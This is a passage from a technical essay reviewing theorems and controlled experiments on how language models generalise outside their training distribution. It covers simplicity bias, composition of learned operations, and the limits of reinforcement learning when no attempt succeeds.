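Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of supervised learning (1996) generalises this example. In the version given by Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples across all yes-or-no classification problems. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) gives an equivalent version, in which, for any given level of error, all learning algorithms have that error in the same number of situations.

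The theorem assumes that every possible labelling is equally likely, so "at least one bit is 1" is no more likely to be the true rule than an arbitrary list of answers. If some labellings are more common in real tasks, a learner that favours them will do better than average. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) relates a learner's performance to its alignment with the real world, meaning how well its guesses match the rules that are actually likely given the training data.

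The theorem only weakly supports the view that models are unintelligent outside their training distribution, because it applies to every input missing from the training sample, including those the training distribution could easily have produced. If its assumption held for arithmetic, a model trained on most two-digit sums could only guess at the rest, but looking up digit rules is enough to solve them.

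The example does show a difference between the two kinds of missing input. If 011 is merely rare in training, it will eventually appear as the sample grows, but if it has zero probability, even an infinite sample doesn't determine its label. The model's answer then depends on something other than the data, such as its architecture or the optimiser.

### A bound that depends on the size of the shift

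Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They argue that its success depends on how far the test questions depart from the training distribution, and they offer a theorem as the foundation for this view:

R_test ≤ R̂_train + 2BΔ + B√(log(1/δ)/2n)

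R_test is the expected loss on the test distribution, R̂_train is the average loss on the n training examples, and B is the largest possible loss. The bound is supposed to hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Δ is the total variation distance between the training and test distributions, the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of cases. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no cases in common.

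If the loss is the error rate, B is 1, so 2BΔ reaches 1 when Δ is 0.5. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound gives no information when Δ is 0.5 or more, even for a model with no training errors and unlimited data.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary, because changing from the training distribution to the test distribution shifts a share Δ of the probability from some cases to others, and each shifted case can add at most B to the loss. The bound is then BΔ, which is uninformative only when Δ is 1. But Δ is 1 in many of the cases that matter, such as training on two-digit sums and testing on three-digit ones. It is also 1 if every test prompt ends in an extra space and no training prompt does, because total variation measures how much the distributions overlap, not how similar their prompts are.

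An upper bound on error is compatible with failure but does not imply it. On three-digit sums, the bound is the same for a memorised table of two-digit sums and a program that carries digits, because both have zero training loss and a Δ of 1, yet only the program succeeds. To prove that models must fail, Zhao and colleagues would need a lower bound on error. Training loss and Δ alone cannot provide a useful one, because the program makes no errors even though Δ is 1.

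The proof also fails to account for the parameters having been fitted to the same sample. The last term of the bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of n independent values is likely to stray from its expected value. The inequality applies to a model chosen before the sample is drawn, but training picks parameters for their low loss on that sample. Suppose a model memorises 10,000 examples from a practically endless supply and answers everything else wrongly. With no distribution shift and δ at 0.05, the upper bound on its error is about 1.2%, but its true error is close to 100%.

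Learning theory has a standard repair, uniform convergence, which Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain. The sample has to be representative for every model in the class at once, so that whichever one training picks, its training loss is close to its expected loss. This makes the bound looser. In a version that Goldblum and colleagues use, with B equal to 1, the last term becomes

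√((log(1/P(h)) + log(1/δ))/2n)

where P(h) is a weight that the analyst gives to model h before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. If h takes a million bits to specify and all models of that length have equal weight, it takes about 140 million examples to bring this term down to 5%. Another repair is to measure the loss on fresh examples from the training distribution, for which the original proof works. Neither repair changes the role of Δ.

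Zhao and colleagues also derive a threshold of novelty beyond which the chance of success falls exponentially. The exponential fall follows from their assumption that each new symbol, operation or combination multiplies the chance of success by a fixed factor below one. The threshold in their proof is never above zero, so it does not mark a point at which failure begins. The evidence for their view therefore has to come from their experiments.

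### Equally good in training, different in use

The problem illustrated by the two rules for three-bit strings also arises in practice. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other distributions, and a procedure that uses only performance on the training distribution cannot distinguish between them.

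To test for this, D'Amour and colleagues trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets, for example, the starting weights. They then gave the models stress tests, which check specific behaviour that matters in practice. Models with equivalent held-out performance got different results on these tests in every area studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records.

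D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a structural mismatch between training and use. In one study they cite, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they considered cancerous. The ink did predict cancer in those data, so the best possible model for the training distribution would use it. Retraining with a new seed would not help, because every run should have the same fault. In an underspecified problem, a sound model may be among several equally good ones, but whether training finds it depends partly on luck, so runs differ.

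Underspecification is a reason to distrust forecasts based on held-out accuracy and generalisations from a single training run, but not to expect every model to fail. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that developers could push models towards the right structure without losing accuracy on the training distribution.

### When the simplest rule is a shortcut

Inductive bias, as well as chance, influences which of the rules that fit its training data a model learns. Every learner has such a bias, a built-in preference for some rules over others, and neural networks tend to fit their data with simple functions. In CoinRun, for example, "go right" is probably a simpler rule than "find the coin and go to it".

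Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, study an idealised learner that always returns the shortest rule consistent with its training data. They measure length in bits, in a description language fixed in advance. If the correct rule takes L bits, then with probability at least 1 − δ the learner's error on new examples from the training distribution is at most

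(L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n

For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and a δ of 0.05, this is about 0.7%. The result assumes that the examples are independent and that all the labels follow the correct rule. Unlike the proof by Zhao and colleagues, it holds even when the learner chose its rule by looking at the sample.

The same preference can select a rule that fails outside the training domain. Suppose the task is to recognise strings in which some number of 0s comes before an equal number of 1s, and the training data contain every string of up to four symbols. Of these, only 01 and 0011 qualify. A rule that lists those two strings makes no mistakes in training and may be shorter than a rule that counts, so the learner may select it and then reject 000111 and every longer string of the same kind. Yang and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that fits the training data and is shorter than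 the intended one.

Longer training strings would remove this shortcut. If training included every string of up to 100 symbols, the list would have 50 entries, and counting would probably be shorter than the list. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) similarly reports that the features a learner with a simplicity bias prefers depend on how much training data it has.

Other shortcuts remain however much data of the same kind the model sees. In another example from Yang and colleagues, a model sees diagrams with two marked points, which lie opposite each other on one ring in the positive examples and on two separate rings in the negative examples. The rule "the points are connected" fits every one of these diagrams and is simpler than the intended rule, which also requires the points to be exactly half a ring apart.

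Yang and colleagues apply this reasoning to chain-of-thought models. An ordinary model reads everything it has written so far, while a recursive model opens a fresh context containing only the current subproblem and passes back only the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that an ordinary transformer can imitate the recursive one with a modest increase in size, so the two models' guarantees for the training distribution differ by little more than a constant factor. But an ordinary model can also use irrelevant cues, such as an earlier number that happens to equal the answer in all the training examples.

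Their main theorem is about a rule that reads the full text, fits the training data, and is shorter than any fitting rule that reads only the current subproblem. Such a rule must get at least one training subproblem wrong when that subproblem appears alone. If it solved every training subproblem alone, it would itself be a fitting rule that needs only the current subproblem, so it would have to be shorter than the shortest rule of that kind, which is a contradiction.

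To test the idea, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary and recursive six-layer transformers to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions and give the last digit. The written working in training was at most 595 tokens long, and both models were nearly perfect on new problems within that limit. The ordinary model's accuracy was 79% on problems with up to 25% more working, 24.5% with 25% to 50% more, and 10.6% with 100% to 150% more, which is about what guessing a digit would give. The recursive model stayed above 98% throughout this range. It fell to 76.4% only when the working was more than five times the training limit, where some subproblems were longer than any in training.

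A long calculation was therefore out of distribution as a whole, but most of its subproblems were familiar, and only the recursive model was built to treat them separately. If a model fits the training data and its answer depends only on the current subproblem, it is guaranteed to solve every subproblem that appeared in training, regardless of the surrounding context, but this guarantee does not extend to new subproblems.

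The theorem describes an ideal learner, and gradient descent does not necessarily find the shortest rule. The theorem also does not show how often real training data allow a shortcut. When they do, the result is consistent with Christiano's claim, because the shortcut lowered the training loss and so training exercised it.

### A bias that suits the world

Goldblum and colleagues argue that simplicity bias is why no-free-lunch theorems matter little in practice. They use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given set of data. Fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string. Averaging over all possible labellings therefore mostly means averaging over noise, which no learner could predict, whereas the labels in real datasets are highly compressible.

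Goldblum and colleagues also present evidence that networks prefer simple patterns even in unfamiliar fields. They converted tables of data, such as records of flight delays, into images and used them to train convolutional networks, which were designed for photographs. The networks still generalised well, and an upper bound on their test error, calculated from how far the trained networks could be compressed, was close to the actual error. The language model GPT-3 assigned exponentially lower probability to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple sequences far more often than complex ones, so part of the preference comes from the architecture.

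This is a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorem, but it does not guarantee success outside the training distribution. The bounds assume that test and training examples come from the same distribution, and Goldblum and colleagues themselves distinguish no-free-lunch results from out-of-distribution failures.

Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, do prove a guarantee for new domains. Their learner chooses parameters β to minimise

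(average training loss) + λR(β)

where R(β) measures the model's complexity and λ sets how much complexity counts. The central assumption is that the true model is the simplest of all those that fit the training domain perfectly. If every alternative is more complex by some fixed margin, the learner's extra loss on the new domain shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n. The proof also requires that the shift changes only the inputs and not their correct answers, that the learner's class of models includes the true one, and that the model has few parameters relative to the data.

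The experiment that motivated this work resembles the three-bit example. Ge and colleagues trained an image generator on circles that could be large or small and blue or red, on a light or dark background. Training covered four of the eight combinations, matching the strings 000, 001, 010 and 100, and the model drew the other four correctly. In a simplified version, a small network learned to copy three numbers. Ge and colleagues also trained networks to give wrong outputs for the missing combinations, and these had larger weights, which the paper treats as a sign of complexity. But those networks had to fit arbitrary extra answers, so the comparison does not rule out a simple shortcut such as "the points are connected".

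Ge et al. and Yang et al. describe much the same mechanism, a bias towards simplicity, but make opposite assumptions about whether the intended rule is simpler than a shortcut. The bias extends the intended rule to new inputs if that rule is the simplest one that fits the training data, but selects a shortcut if the shortcut is simpler. Which rule is simpler depends on the task and the training data. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) identifies real tasks for which the simplicity bias of standard networks is not the best choice.

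Sterkenburg and colleagues raise a deeper objection, arguing that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model to good generalisation. Classical theory makes that connection only for the simplicity of a whole class of models, but recent explanations of deep learning appeal to properties of the individual model, such as small weights. On their view, these explanations therefore rely on a substantial, unstated assumption about the world. The bounds based on description length do not fully answer this objection, because they hold for any description language chosen in advance, including one in which counting takes a million bits and some strange rule takes ten.

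### Long tasks made of practised steps

A model may be able to solve an unfamiliar task if it has practised all the steps. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, prove a bound for a model that has trained on single steps but never on the complete task:

R_task ≤ (Bk/log 2) · (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T)

T is the number of steps, k the number of tokens the model writes in each step, and B the largest possible loss on a token. Rᵢ is the expected loss on step i when all the earlier steps are correct.

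The proof starts from the model's first wrong step. Until then, the model has been working from correct steps like those in its training data. It writes a wrong token only if it gave the right token a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that token is at least log 2, or (log 2)/k when averaged over the step's k tokens. A step with a low expected loss is therefore rarely wrong, and the chance of any mistake is at most the sum of the chances for the individual steps. If each step fails 1% of the time, a ten-step task fails at most 10% of the time. For 100 steps, the bound reaches 100% and gives no information.

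The result assumes that the loss has a cap, that the model always writes its most probable token, and that each written state contains everything the next step needs. It also assumes that the steps in training come from the same distribution as the correct steps in the new task. If the distributions differ, Liang and colleagues add a term for the difference at each step, so distribution shift remains a problem on a smaller scale. They do account for the model having been fitted to its training sample. The theory covers supervised training on written steps, but not reinforcement learning or search.

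Liang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-4B, an open language model, with tasks that combined operations such as reversing or rotating a string of symbols. After training on three-step tasks with written working, the model solved 99.3% of new three-step tasks and 79.3% of nine-step tasks. Without written working, it solved 75.9% and 5.1%. When one operation appeared in the training data only in single-step tasks, the model still solved 67% to 87% of nine-step tasks, depending on the operation. The model relied on having the complete state written out, since leaving the input and the list of remaining operations out of the working cut its average accuracy on seven-step tasks from 85.4% to 67.6%.

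Training on single steps alone worked less well. The model solved 91.8% of three-step tasks but only 22.3% of nine-step tasks. If steps had failed independently and at the same rate in both, it would have solved about 77% of the nine-step tasks (0.918³), so individual steps must have become less reliable in longer tasks. This is probably because the written state included the list of remaining operations, which was longer than anything in single-step training. If so, the assumption about matching steps failed even in an experiment designed around the theorem.

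### Competent agents and world models

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent has learned to achieve many different goals, its behaviour must contain a world model, meaning a way to predict how likely each action is to lead from one state of the environment to another.

Suppose a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability P. A researcher lets the agent press either a blue button, in which case it succeeds if the gate opens on at most k of the next 100 pulls, or a red button, in which case it succeeds if the gate opens on more than k. A competent agent presses the button that gives it the better chance of success. As the researcher raises k from 0 to 100, the agent switches from red to blue, and the researcher can estimate P from the value of k at which it switches.

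For an estimate P̂ that a researcher obtains in this way, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P)/((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the largest number of successive subgoals the agent can handle. The agent must achieve each goal with a probability at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the error is at most about 0.075.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, where the agent can get from any state to any other and the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole environment and does not choose its actions at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that act randomly and see only part of their environment, though the extension to random behaviour requires δ to be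 below one half. The agent must also plan over several steps, because Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the next state need not have a world model.

Richens and colleagues suggest that this could explain how agents generalise. The proof requires only that an agent be competent at a small set of simple goals, and a model of the environment is in principle enough to work out how to achieve any other goal there. Training on a few kinds of task might therefore give an agent the knowledge it needs for many more.

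This may explain generalisation, but it does not guarantee it. The theorem assumes an agent that is already competent at the goals in question. It does not prove that training will produce such an agent, or that the agent uses its world model to plan. A huge table listing the right action for each of these goals in every situation would also contain a world model in this sense, but it could do nothing with a goal that was not in the table. The agent may also know little about rare events, including disasters, because the error can be large relative to P when P is small.

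The theorem also concerns new goals in an unchanged environment, whereas many distribution shifts change the environment. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent that performs well under a large enough set of such shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to these shifts takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. An agent that knows only that low barometer readings accompany storms can use the barometer to plan a voyage. If someone tampers with the barometer, the agent also needs to know that the reading does not cause the storm.

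## Experiments in which the training data are fully known

Theorems about generalisation rest on assumptions that real models may not meet, so researchers also need experiments. With an ordinary language model, they often can't tell whether a test is new to the model. Even if someone wrote a riddle this morning, the training text may contain the same riddle with different animals.

Researchers can avoid this problem by inventing the tasks. In the most controlled design, they train a model from scratch only on data generated by a program. In a cheaper design, they teach made-up operations to a released language model. They then control all its practice with those operations, but not the general abilities it gained in pre-training. In some of the studies below, researchers have even less control, because they use ordinary mathematics and choose only the data for the last stage of training.

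Some models fail almost completely at tasks that differ slightly from their training, while others solve harder problems than any they have seen. Differences in what was missing from training explain much of this apparent conflict. A model may never have practised a primitive, which is a basic skill or operation that harder tasks combine with others. Or it may have practised every primitive but never a particular combination, or combined them only in shorter problems.

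Many of the studies report pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts on average has a pass@1 of 1%, but its pass@128, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts succeeds, is about 72%. If training raises only pass@1, the model may just have become more reliable at something it could already do. A rise in pass@128 is better evidence of a new ability.

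### A setting the model has barely seen

*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) has the cleanest design. Its models had 100 million parameters and were trained on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. For each problem, a program generated a network of quantities that depend on one another, then turned it into a story about zoos, schools or film festivals. Difficulty was measured by the number of arithmetic operations. An answer counted as correct only if every step of the working was correct, which ruled out lucky guesses.

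In one experiment, most of the pre-training problems were about zoos and had between 2 and 20 operations. The rest were about schools and had only two, and their share varied between models. Every model then went through the same reinforcement learning, in which half the problems were about schools and had up to 20 operations. Models failed to learn the school problems if these had made up 0% or 0.1% of pre-training. If they had made up 1%, the models learned to solve even school problems with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

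All these models had learned arithmetic from the zoo problems. The missing primitive was the ability to apply it to a story about schools. The reinforcement learning included about 100,000 school problems, so the models did eventually see plenty of them, but they could not learn from problems they never solved. The training algorithm, called GRPO, has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt i the score

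Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then makes attempts with positive scores more likely and attempts with negative scores less likely. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the mean and no attempt stands out. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, point out that such a problem contributes nothing to the update, and neither does one that the model always solves.

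A problem can therefore be in the training distribution without exercising the skill needed to solve it. Something similar happens in the two-branch model when the gate never opens, but here the model's own failures are the cause.

The threshold of about 1% depends on the details of the experiment. In another run, school problems again made up 0.1% of pre-training but covered the full range of 2 to 20 operations. Those models became substantially better at school problems even when the reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. A small number of examples covering the full range evidently helped more than the same amount of text about two-operation problems. The mix of problems in reinforcement learning also mattered. After pre-training with 1% two-operation school problems, the models gained little in the school setting if at most 1% of the reinforcement-learning problems were about schools,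 but pass@128 rose by more than 76 points when 10% were.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the structures of correct school solutions with those of the zoo problems. On easier school problems, the models mostly reused the zoo structures. On problems with 11 to 20 operations, they produced more structures that did not closely match any zoo problem, especially if pre-training had included enough about schools.

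### New combinations of familiar operations

Zhao and colleagues, who proposed the bound based on total variation distance, tested their view in an artificial world of letters called DataAlchemy. One of its two main operations moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which gives PPLEA. They trained small language models from scratch to apply two operations in a row and to write out the working before the answer.

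The models were right 100% of the time on pairs of operations they had practised. The researchers then trained models on three of the four possible pairs and tested them on the fourth, which was moving the first letter to the end twice. The working was right every time, but the final answer was almost always wrong, so only 0.01% of the responses were entirely correct.

Other models practised the two different operations in one order and then had to apply them in the opposite order. This time the models reached every correct answer through incorrect working. The order does not affect the result, so a model could repeat the working it had learned and still reach the correct answer. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models were imitating patterns in their training data instead of reasoning.

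The models failed on the fourth pair even though they had practised moving the first letter to the end both as a first step and as a second step. The training did little to favour composition as a general skill, because a model can get a perfect score on three pairs by learning three separate routines. The three pairs also had only two different outcomes, since the two mixed pairs always give the same answer. The other pair moves each letter 13 places through the alphabet twice, which brings it back to where it started.

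Liang and colleagues got much better results by training a model on three-step tasks built from several operations, and it went on to solve most nine-step tasks. But the model had also been through ordinary pre-training, so this does not prove that the variety of operations made the difference.

Zhao and colleagues repaired the failure by fine-tuning the models on data that included the missing kind of task. The models learned it quickly when it made up only about three in every 20,000 examples, so they must already have had most of what they needed. However, fine-tuning added the task to the training distribution, so the repair is not an example of out-of-distribution generalisation.

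The models generalised just as poorly to other lengths. After training on four-letter strings, they failed on strings of three or five letters, often adding or dropping letters so that the output had four.

### Practising the parts or the whole

Lifan Yuan and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion in a 2025 paper on learning f(g(x)) from f and g. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), they first taught models individual functions on strings without showing them the composition. Reinforcement learning then taught the models to compose the functions, and this skill transferred to other settings.

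This is consistent with the letter experiments, because the two studies withheld different things. Zhao and colleagues excluded the missing pair from every stage of training. Yuan and colleagues excluded compositions from the first stage, but then used composed problems in reinforcement learning. Their result suggests that a model can learn to combine skills when training rewards it for doing so. It does not show that a model gains this ability just by learning the individual skills.

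*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared practice on single operations with practice on sequences of them. The tasks involved data structures, the standard ways programs store information. A single-operation task might be to insert the number 4 at a given position in a list. A composed task was a series of insertions and deletions, each applied to the result of the last. The researchers gave the open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct the same number of reinforcement-learning steps on one kind of task or the other.

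Training on single operations often improved those operations but improved mixed series little or not at all. Training on series improved the series and did about as well as single-operation training on the single operations. The gap was widest when the model had to carry out several separate chains of operations and then combine the results. All versions of the model were nearly perfect at the individual operations in that task, but the performance of the version trained only on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the composed problems grew.

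He and colleagues give two reasons. Small errors accumulate over a series of steps, and the series puts the model in intermediate situations that practice on single steps may never have covered. The second problem probably also affected Liang and colleagues' model, which did much worse when trained only on single steps.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap in more advanced mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on pairs of separate skills and tested it on problems that needed both. The separate skills often improved greatly, with accuracy on one kind of geometry problem rising by nearly 70 percentage points from 13%. Accuracy on the combined problems mostly improved little or not at all, although it rose by 7.5 and 15 points for two of the pairs. Replacing either skill in those two pairs with a neighbouring one made the gain much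 smaller.

These combined problems require more than applying one skill after the other. In one case, the model was trained to find the greatest common divisor of two integers and the roots of a polynomial, and then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. Someone who can do the first two tasks must still work out how the idea of a common divisor carries over to polynomials. That step may count as a missing primitive, so the failure does not show that the model was unable to combine what it knew. The pre-training data may also have included such problems.

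### Composition as a skill of its own

If practising the parts is not enough, a model may also need to practise combining them. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) tested this in *Select and Improve*, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and a form of arithmetic with only the numbers 0 to 10, where results wrap around after 10. Each problem gives the numbers new random names, which makes it harder for the model to rely on arithmetic it learned in pre-training.

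Some problems were chains of smaller ones, in which the answer to one became an input to the next. The researchers fine-tuned one set of models on single problems and chains of two, and another on single problems only. They then trained both sets with reinforcement learning on chains of three to five. The models that had seen chains of two improved substantially on the longer chains, but the others did not improve, although they had practised all the smaller skills. Krishnamurthy and colleagues note that this is in tension with the result of Yuan and colleagues.

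They found the same dependence on earlier examples for whole methods of solution. Some of their problems gave a starting number and a list of steps and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. It is natural to work forwards through the steps in the first kind and backwards in the second. A model fine-tuned only on examples of forward working solved 10.7% of long problems of the second kind, and 11.0% after reinforcement learning on such problems. Guessing at random among the eleven possible answers would give about 9%.

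A model trained on both methods at first chose between them roughly at random. Reinforcement learning soon taught it to match the method to the problem, and its overall accuracy on long problems rose from 47.0% to 95.7%. In these experiments, reinforcement learning selected and strengthened methods the model already had, but never produced a new one.

### When no attempt succeeds

Qu proposes an explanation for why some models learn to compose primitives through reinforcement learning and others do not. On this account, a model must know the primitives and also occasionally produce a complete correct solution, because without one it earns no reward and training has nothing to strengthen.

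Qu tested this with two operations on five-digit strings. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, so 12345 becomes 23451. Operation G adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0, so 12345 becomes 42345. Each test problem required two to four operations and included both F and G. Three small models received different kinds of supervised practice and then identical reinforcement learning, which rewarded an answer only if every step of the working was correct. The table gives their pass@1 before and after the reinforcement learning.

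| Supervised practice | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 mixed sequences | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
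| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After practising F and G separately, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning helped only Gemma. According to its training logs, Gemma had already solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each before reinforcement learning, and these few successes were apparently enough for training to build on. Qu looked for this explanation only after seeing the result, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

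Practising the operations separately still helped. With a hundred mixed sequences, reinforcement learning worked if the model already knew both F and G, but not if it knew only F. Models that learned G only from 300 mixed sequences used it correctly in some complete solutions, but almost always failed when the problem asked for G alone, which they had not practised.

The explanation fits Yuan and colleagues' result if their models occasionally composed two functions correctly on their own. It also fits the models that never learned school problems. The eleven-number experiment is harder to explain this way, because Krishnamurthy and colleagues rewarded any correct final answer, whatever the working. A model that guesses at random among eleven numbers has a one in eleven chance of being right, so a group of eight attempts includes at least one rewarded guess about 53% of the time. Those models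 could have earned rewards and still learned nothing about composition, since a lucky guess involves no correct procedure for training to strengthen. The model therefore has to produce valid solutions often enough for training to favour them over guesses.

Qu acknowledges that the experiments do not yet show that testing primitives separately improves predictions beyond checking how often the model finds complete solutions. Gemma's result also shows that 64 failed attempts do not prove that success is impossible.

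### Deeper problems than any in training

The clearest successes outside the training distribution are on problems that take more operations than those in training. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues pre-trained their models only on problems with 2 to 10 operations. Given 128 attempts, these models could solve some problems with 11 to 14 operations, but almost none with 15 to 20.

The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different depths. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both for that range and for problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were deeper than any in either stage of training. The largest gain in these tests was 42 points. To solve the deeper problems, the models had to extend a familiar procedure by several steps.

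The depth of the practice problems mattered a great deal. Practice on problems with 7 to 10 operations made the models more reliable within the original range but did not raise pass@128 there. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were so hard that the reward hardly improved. Zhang and colleagues recommend practice on problems that a model usually fails but sometimes solves. This range shifts to harder problems as the model improves, much as it did when Lee and colleagues' model taught itself to add longer and longer numbers.

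The mix of problems in pre-training also affected how much reinforcement learning helped the models solve problems with more operations. When a fifth of the pre-training problems came from the hard end of the range, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by more than 22 points, the largest gain of any mixture compared. When hard problems were more common, the models did better before reinforcement learning but gained less from it. Rewarding correct working as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on problems with 15 to 20 operations by 4 to 5 points.

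Xu and colleagues tested depth in ordinary mathematics by linking existing problems so that a model needed the answer to one to start the next. If the answer to the first problem was 7, for example, they called it X, replaced a 1 in the second problem with Y, and added that Y is 6 less than X. They trained models on either single problems or linked pairs, then tested them on chains of three, averaging the scores over eight attempts.

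| Model size (parameters) | Trained on single problems | Trained on linked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40.3% | 69.4% |
| 8 billion | 46.4% | 73.7% |
| 14 billion | 70.1% | 80.4% |
| 30 billion | 58.5% | 78.4% |

Training on pairs of linked problems clearly improved performance on chains of three. Part of the gain may come from familiarity with the odd wording that the pairs and chains shared. But the linking itself mattered for performance on standard tests. After training on prompts that contained two unlinked problems, the 4-billion-parameter model did worse on those tests than after training on single problems. Giving the model the intermediate value also removed the benefit.

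The scores in the middle column are high for models that were given no linked problems during reinforcement learning. This may mean that the models could already combine skills, but all started from Qwen3 base models, whose pre-training data are not fully known and may have contained many multi-part problems.

Training on easier problems does not always help much with harder ones. In one of the tests by Sun and colleagues, reinforcement learning on the two easiest levels of greatest-common-divisor problems raised accuracy on the third level only from 6% to 10%. Training on the first four levels left accuracy on the fifth unchanged at 3%. On logic puzzles, however, training on the two easiest levels improved accuracy on harder puzzles by 53 percentage points.

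### Which claim do the results test?

Christiano's claim predicts that a model will not have an elaborate skill if training never exercised any part that could produce it. The most direct tests are therefore those in which a primitive was missing. Models that never learned to read school problems could not solve them, models that had practised only F could not use G, and models that had seen only forward working did not discover backward working. Each experiment could have contradicted the claim, but none did. They give it only limited support, however, because a model can fail for many reasons and the researchers measured behaviour without identifying the parts responsible.

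The experiments with missing combinations test Christiano's claim only if composition counts as one of the parts a model must practise. Otherwise, a model that has practised F and G could succeed or fail on sequences of both without contradicting the claim. But combining operations takes computation, such as choosing the next step and passing on the last result. The results of Krishnamurthy and colleagues suggest that models may have to practise this computation before they can extend it, in which case Christiano's claim would apply to composition as well as to the primitives.

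On the stronger reading, a model cannot behave intelligently when its inputs lie outside the training distribution, so it should fail on new combinations and greater depths. Zhao and colleagues' models behaved almost exactly this way. But the models that solved problems with 15 to 20 operations after training on at most 14 are a further counterexample to the stronger reading. In that study, the researchers knew every training example, and the strict scoring excluded lucky answers.

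### From small models to large ones

A single model can disprove a universal statement, so the case against the stronger reading does not depend on model size. The explanation for why models learn nothing from problems they never solve also holds for a model of any size trained with that method, because it follows from the formula for the score. The failure rates and thresholds, however, may change with size.

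The figure of about 1% for school problems comes from one small architecture and 10 billion tokens of text. In a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, a topic that made up only 0.1% would have as much text as Zhang and colleagues used in total. Gu and colleagues' experiments with invented biographies also suggest that larger models start to learn rare material when it makes up a smaller share of the training data. A developer who applied the 1% threshold to a large model would probably underestimate what it can learn.

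Zhao and colleagues found that models of different sizes failed in similar ways. They trained models with 62,000 to 3 billion parameters from scratch, and fine-tuned two pretrained models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, on the letter tasks. This is good evidence that adding parameters does not make up for very narrow training. It is much weaker evidence about models with broad training, because fine-tuning on a few letter operations may teach even a capable model to follow a few fixed routines.

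Large language models are larger than most of these test models and are trained on more varied data. Those data include many examples of people combining one skill with another, which the models in several of these experiments lacked. This is a reason to expect large language models to combine skills more freely, but experiments with invented operations on small models cannot establish how much more.

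## Does general intelligence generalise reliably?

Rohin Shah questioned whether models generalise badly, most strongly in the case of general intelligence. A model with very general abilities might cope with unfamiliar situations that narrower models can't handle, or it might just have been trained on more things. To tell these possibilities apart, we first need to define general intelligence.

### Breadth and efficiency

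On one definition, general intelligence is breadth of competence. A chess engine has a narrow ability, while a model that can draft contracts, repair programs and explain symptoms has a more general one. Breadth helps with new tasks because a model that has practised more primitives has more to combine. Suppose a model has succeeded at n tasks drawn at random from a large collection, and every success rate seemed equally likely beforehand. By the same reasoning as for a clean record in training, the chance that it fails at the next task is

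1/(n + 2)

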